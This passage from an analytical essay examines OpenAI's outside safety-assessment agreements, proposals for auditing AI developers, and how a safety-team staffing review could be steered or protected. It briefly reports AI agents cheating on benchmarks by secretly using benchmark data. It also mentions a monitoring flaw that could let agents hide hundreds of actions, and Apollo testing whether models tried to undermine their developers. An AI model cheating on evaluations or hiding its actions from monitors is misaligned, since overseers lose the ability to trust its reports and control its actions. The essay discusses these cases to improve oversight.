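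Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions, and its reports will list any questions it could not assess. The terms also prohibit removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, which is an improvement on the June terms. This rule will be hard to enforce because the information that reveals a risk is often also a trade secret.

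Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against an assessor who repeats a rumour or misunderstands an engineer. But OpenAI already chooses which staff Apollo meets, and the rule also gives it influence over which staff accounts reach the public.

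Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. There is nothing wrong with that, and it may well make the models safer. But OpenAI shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny in the same way as a report Apollo writes for the public.

### Whether this kept the promise

Most of the criticism is that OpenAI promised employee-level access and delivered something much narrower. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. According to thezvi, the assessors have no access to Slack, where companies hold much of their everyday discussion. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argued that they made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. One of them, Balesni, had earlier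 watched assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

OpenAI's announcement said the company published its procedures to advance discussion about norms for embedded assessments, "which have yet to be standardized". The company called this a first phase, which may reasonably be small, and connected it with its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's view that the access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

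OpenAI had existing work to draw on, although no binding standard exists. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a standard called AEF-1 on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. OpenAI's own *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, covers how to run and report tests but not who controls publication. The lack of a binding standard also doesn't explain why the company fell short of a promise its chief executive had made two months earlier.

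Some critics do not want the companies to set the terms. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Hugging Face report wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this for incidents above a set severity if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

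### Why the assessors accept

METR has explained why it accepts terms it knows are imperfect. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and that checking a report for accidental disclosures is reasonable. It also saw value in testing how outside evaluation might work "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". After the Hugging Face investigation, it praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company's own inquiry was still under way, and hoped this would set a precedent.

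Private findings can also be useful. In the monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, though the assessors had not verified the fixes. If METR and Redwood had refused the job because of the redaction terms, OpenAI might not have known about those flaws.

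This is a good argument for doing the work, but it does little to show how much the public should rely on the result. If every assessor accepts restrictive terms in the hope of better ones, a company has little reason to improve them. METR helps by printing its terms at the top of a report, so readers can discount the findings accordingly and compare agreements.

### A proposal for auditing AI developers

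*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter arrangements, in which auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. Brundage formerly led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though not all of them endorse every claim in the paper.

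The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper describes this as the best practice in use as of January 2026. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 auditors would take still less on trust, and AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as infeasible for now.

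By this description, METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than anything in OpenAI's November agreements, each of which covers one part of the company's work. The Hugging Face investigation examined confidential records in depth but excluded the company's safeguards and its response. Deep access alone would therefore not make an audit AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing their financial relationships with developers and observing a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and working for a developer, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own criteria and could change the scope when something new came up. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Their boards would see the full report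 even if the public saw only a redacted one. Conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. NASA's safety panel could have put a similar expiry date on its approval.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits, and devote an appendix to the subject. They want philanthropists, investors and insurers to join AI companies in funding checks on the quality of audits. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms.

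METR already works without fees from the companies it assesses and relies on donations instead. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers can still choose their assessors under this arrangement, and donors may have preferences of their own. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random. That would be harder with AI developers because few organisations have the skills to assess them, but a third party could still choose among those that do.

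### Staffing and safety commitments

None of the reported terms covers whether a developer has enough safety staff. OpenAI's four agreements also don't cover whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, though thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded assessor. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, because it would include information on how test results affect model release decisions.

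Anthropic's agreement is broader, since it lets METR publish on the company's risks, incidents and practices. That could include staffing, though METR doesn't have to examine it. Work on other subjects can also raise the question of whether a company is complying with its own policy. After METR's November report, Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

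Brundage and colleagues propose that audits routinely check whether a company's practices match its stated policies. Auditors could see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company divides its computing power. An assessor could use the same access to review staffing, but would need to be free to publish what they heard. Under Apollo's rule on attestation, if several engineers told an assessor that their team was too small, the assessor could not report it unless OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence, such as work records, established it.

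## How a safety staffing review at an AI developer could be steered or protected

An assessor who had a safety team's work records could calculate how many people the team needs. Many health services already plan this way, using the method described in the World Health Organization's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*. According to the manual, which was first published in 1998, businesses had long planned from workloads, but health services first tried the method in the late 1990s.

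### Counting the work

Planners first work out how many hours one person has in a year. *The implementation process of the Workload Indicators Staffing Need (WISN) method*, which deals with midwives in Greek hospitals, gives a formula equivalent to

(*A* − *B* − *C* − *D* − *E*) × *F*.

Here *A* is the number of possible working days, *B* to *E* are the days lost to public holidays, annual leave, sick leave and other absences such as training, and *F* is the length of the working day in hours. Someone with 260 possible days, 60 days of absence and a 7.5-hour day has 1,500 working hours.

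Planners then list the tasks and set a standard time for each, which is how long a well-trained, motivated person needs to do it properly under local conditions. The rest is the same arithmetic as in any staffing calculation, with allowances for meetings and other work that isn't tied to a particular task.

*A Comparative Analysis of Multi‐Criteria Decision‐Making Methods and Workload Indicators of Staffing* (Jangi, Shayan Babokani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to IT staff at 27 district health networks in Iran. Nobody had kept records of their work, so the staff spent a month writing down every task and how long it took. Some safety teams may also lack such records. After leave, sickness and rest, each IT worker had 125.1 hours available that month, or about 1,500 a year at the same rate. Meetings, training and correspondence took about a quarter of the recorded time.

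Only 21 of the networks produced enough records to use. Thirteen of these had too few IT staff, four had about the right number and four had slightly too many. People who log their own hours have a reason to exaggerate them, but the surpluses at four networks make the result more believable.

The formula is simple, and most of the judgment goes into the standard times. *Nursing Personnel Planning for Rural Hospitals in Burdwan District, West Bengal, India* describes interviews with experienced nurses about how long each task should take. When they disagreed, the researchers averaged three experts' opinions. A commissioner who chose the three experts could change the result without changing the formula.

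WISN also counts the work that staff actually do. If a safety team has been understaffed for a year and has skipped some of its tests, those tests are left out of its workload, and the team may look adequately staffed. A reviewer can guard against this by listing the tasks that the company's safety policy requires but nobody carried out.

### From 26 people to 18

Suppose an AI developer's safety team tests ten model releases a year, investigates 300 incidents and keeps one person on watch around the clock. Management has already budgeted for 18 people. The table shows a first estimate of the work and a revised one, both invented for this example.

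| Work in a year | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 model releases | 1,800 hours each, 18,000 in total | 900 hours each, 9,000 in total |
| 300 incidents | 40 hours each, 12,000 in total | 30 hours each, 9,000 in total |
| One post, day and night | 8,760 hours | 8,760 hours |
| Total | 38,760 hours | 26,760 hours |
| People needed, at 1,500 hours each | 25.8, or about 26 | 17.8, or about 18 |

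A manager could defend every line of the revised estimate. Some releases are small updates to a model that the team has already tested, and the team can reuse its test software. Many incidents turn out to be false alarms. The manager has not changed the round-the-clock post, which makes the revision look restrained. Nobody has falsified anything, and a reviewer who heard these arguments one at a time might sincerely accept them all.

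The first estimate isn't neutral either. It leaves out meetings and training, and if these took a quarter of everyone's time, as in Iran, the team would need about 34 people. But the person on watch probably has quiet hours, and if half of that time could go to incidents, the requirement would fall to about 23. A reviewer who simply defended 26 would be serving the staff instead of management.

An annual total can also hide a staff shortage in one quarter. If four of the ten releases came in the same three months, along with 25% of the year's incidents, the team would need about 33 people for that period on the first estimate. The total also doesn't show whether the team has the right skills. Eighteen people could be enough to cover the hours, but only one of them might understand biological weapons.

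Past time records are the quickest way to test the revision. The reviewer should start with the hours per release, because halving them accounts for six of the eight missing posts. If last year's releases took between 1,600 and 2,000 hours each, management needs to explain why the next ones will take 900. The records could also support management's estimate, for instance if the last three releases had already come down to 1,000 hours.

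Time records are becoming harder to keep, though. In an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers, METR (2026) found that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. A reviewer could instead ask staff at random moments what they are working on and use the answers to estimate each task's share of their time.

A second estimate by someone who doesn't know the budget would help too. Jangi and colleagues compared WISN with another method, based on the number of computers, the number of sites and the distance to them, and the two agreed in 15 of 21 networks. But much of that agreement came from how the methods were set up, because the researchers had calibrated the second method on two networks that WISN had found properly staffed, and the same nine experts had guided both. At an AI developer, the second reviewer should get the task list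 but neither the budget nor the first reviewer's times. Having one reviewer make an estimate before looking at management's figure isn't enough, since doing so made no detectable difference to the auditors in the laboratory.

The reviewer could also publish a range. If each release takes 1,600 to 2,000 hours and each incident takes 35 to 45, the team needs about 24 to 28 people. Management can still choose 18, but it can no longer present 18 as the result of the calculation. A range as wide as 18 to 34 could be used to justify almost any budget, so the reviewer has to publish the assumptions behind both ends.

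### Whether AI agents can do the work

The best argument for halving the hours per release is that AI agents now do much of the testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, has the most detailed figures from a developer. By October, agents working without help finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

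These averages hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. They answered 72% of technical questions successfully but managed only 29% of the work of building environments for training and evaluation, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A safety team does both kinds of work, so it may be able to hand over much of its log reading while still needing people to build new tests.

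Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices. People presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well. If so, the success rate across all of a safety team's work would be lower than the published one.

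A rough calculation shows how far these figures go towards 18. Let *s* be the share of tasks that agents finish correctly and *c* the time a person spends checking each result, as a fraction of the time it would take to do the task by hand. If people redo every failure from scratch, the fraction of human time that remains is

*c* + (1 − *s*).

If agents succeed 46% of the time (*s*) and checking their work takes an assumed 20% of the original time (*c*), people still spend 74% of the original time. A release that took 1,800 hours would take 1,332, and the team would need about 23 people. To halve the hours with the same checking time, agents would have to succeed 70% of the time.

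This may be unfair to the agents, because a failed attempt often contains something useful. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent can save people hours even if it couldn't have finished the task alone. But checking may also take more than 20%, since work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out.

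Staff at the developers are more enthusiastic than these success rates suggest. When OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that would cut a team of 26 to about 16, which is below even management's budget. But the question was hypothetical, covered only three months and wasn't specifically about safety work.

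Self-reports like these can be far too high. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found only a doubling in the company's overall progress, though individual output and company-wide progress needn't match. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. A finance department that used the polls to set headcount could cut a safety team to a twelfth of its size.

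The most impressive evidence for replacing safety researchers comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. They also collected ideas for reducing seven of the ten from 28 experienced safety researchers. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

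Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents in some ways. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to improve it, whereas the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts. The agents also had a score to aim for, on benchmarks that people had chosen. Monitoring caught cheating, such as secret use of benchmark data, in about 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the measures, agents search for methods and people refine what they find. This would justify people spending fewer hours on the search, but it is weak evidence about how many people a company needs to decide whether a model is safe to release.

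That decision is harder to hand over because nobody has an answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents built from the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent may be a poor check on the first. Their main concern is with AI much more capable than people, and they argue their case without measuring it. If they are right, however, *c* may have to rise as agents improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to find.

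Agents create safety work as well as doing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move to each new stage, monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools, and continuous attempts to break out of the company's own test environments. All of this would be hard to do under a plan that halves the hours per release. In its November report, OpenAI also recorded a 77% increase between January and September in the documented weeks people worked on safety and alignment, through hiring and transfers. Part of that growth followed the Hugging Face attack and may have made up for an earlier shortage. But OpenAI was adding people to safety work in the same months that its agents became much more reliable.

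A company that believes its agents can replace eight people could test this before cutting the posts. It could keep the full team for two releases, let agents do as much as possible, and record the human hours, including time spent on checking and corrections. Someone else could then look for problems that the agents and their supervisors had missed. If each release really took 900 human hours and nothing important was missed, the company would have good evidence for the smaller budget. In 1996, the Shuttle safety panel likewise recommended reducing the work before the workforce.

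### Who appoints the reviewer, and to answer what

Nobody has published a test of any safeguard on a staffing review at an AI developer, so the evidence comes from other fields. Support is strongest for having someone other than management appoint the reviewer, and the best evidence for this is the Gujarat experiment, although it also changed the auditors' pay and added checks. At an AI developer, a regulator or a committee of directors who don't run the company could appoint the reviewer. WHO's method spreads control over a steering committee, a technical task force and expert working groups (Kunjumen et al., 2022). Letting the executive who set the budget chair the steering committee would defeat the purpose.

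Having someone outside the company appoint the reviewer adds little cost, since the company pays for a review either way. The main objection is that very few people understand frontier safety work, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends there. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where one organisation lacks the expertise, several could form a consortium or subcontract parts of the work. This suits a staffing review particularly well, because a workload analyst from a hospital or an airline could do the counting and would need only one or two safety specialists to judge whether the task list and the times make sense.

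Fixed terms of reference would stop a commissioner from narrowing the question once the early results look bad. The question should be how many people the work needs, not whether 18 can manage. The terms should also require the reviewer to cost the present team and list every assumption. The evidence for fixing the terms is moderate and comes mainly from the survey of British academics who evaluated government policies. Fixing them costs almost nothing. However, fixed terms could keep reviewers from pursuing unexpected findings, so the terms should let the reviewer widen the question but not let the company narrow it.

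### A freeze on cuts, and interviews with staff

Under a freeze, the company dismisses nobody from the safety team until the reviewer has reported. The evidence for a freeze is a few past cases, such as Stafford, where the count of nurses came more than a year after the cuts. No experiment has tested one. *Applying the workload indicators of staffing need (WISN) method in Namibia* recommends the method because managers can see how a decision would affect staffing needs before they make it, an advantage that is lost if the posts are already gone.

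The freeze is the most expensive of the safeguards. Keeping eight people for an extra three months costs two years of salary, or $1 million assuming each person costs $500,000 a year. The company may also have good reasons to hurry, and a reviewer who opposed the cuts could delay them by working slowly. A 90-day limit would deal with both problems reasonably well. The company would also have to keep filling vacancies during the freeze. Otherwise it could shrink to 18 people without dismissing anyone.

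Reviewers also need to be able to talk to staff without asking management's permission. Employees know which tests they skipped and which night shifts nobody covered, which may not be written down anywhere. The evidence that unrestricted interviews improve reviews is indirect, but reviewers are unlikely to discover skipped work if the company chooses whom they interview. Interviewing 26 people for two hours each would take only 52 hours of staff time.

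The usual objection to interviewing staff is confidentiality, and a non-disclosure agreement can handle most of it. A harder problem is that staff have an interest in the result. Few people will tell a reviewer that their own team is too large, so the reviewer should ask for dated examples of work that the team dropped or rushed, and compare them with the records. Fear can also discourage staff from saying that their team is too small, particularly at OpenAI since it dismissed three outspoken safety researchers. Promising anonymity offers little protection in a small team, because a manager can often guess who said what. If the reviewer interviews everyone, at least nobody can be singled out for having taken part.

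### Publication, checks and replies

A reviewer's right to publish prevents a company from burying a bad result, or from commissioning three reviews and releasing the best. It also exposes errors that a private reader might miss. In its public review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, METR pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more response options. A single case can't show how often publication improves reviews, but the risk of selective release is reason enough to give this safeguard a high priority.

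Companies will object that the report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where the defences are weak. They are right about the details, and it would be dangerous to publish which system nobody watches at night. Total hours, the range of staff needed and the current headcount are much less sensitive, and last year's number of releases is already public. A redacted public version, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would leave out the dangerous details, and the reviewer and the company could agree in advance to keep the totals in. The reviewer would also need the right to use what employees said, which Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI restricts.

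The Gujarat reform offers some support for back-checks, though they were only one part of it. In a staffing review, a second analyst could examine a random sample of the incidents. If the time per incident typically differs from the average by about 20 hours, a sample of 30 would estimate the average to within about 7 hours, which is enough to distinguish an average of 40 hours from one of 30. If there are only ten releases in a year, the analyst should check them all. The same analyst could return six months after the review to count the overdue tests and the unpaid overtime.

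This might add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of the review. The small talent pool is again the main difficulty, because the second analyst may be a friend of the first or a competitor for the next contract. It matters less here than in the main review, since most of the checking involves logs and calendars and doesn't require a safety researcher.

The last safeguard is a duty to answer, which would require the board to state, within a month or so, which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. This takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weak. The Shuttle panel's warnings had no effect on the cuts when NASA only had to receive them, but nobody has compared organisations that must reply with similar ones that don't have to. Boards can also meet such a duty with empty phrases such as "We take staffing seriously".

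Requiring the review to recommend a specific number of staff makes this harder. A board that receives a recommendation for 25 people may reasonably settle on 20, because it has to weigh safety staff against the company's other needs, and a reviewer shouldn't be able to overrule it. But the board should then have to publish its own calculation, including the hours it expects each task to take and the tasks it is willing to leave undone.
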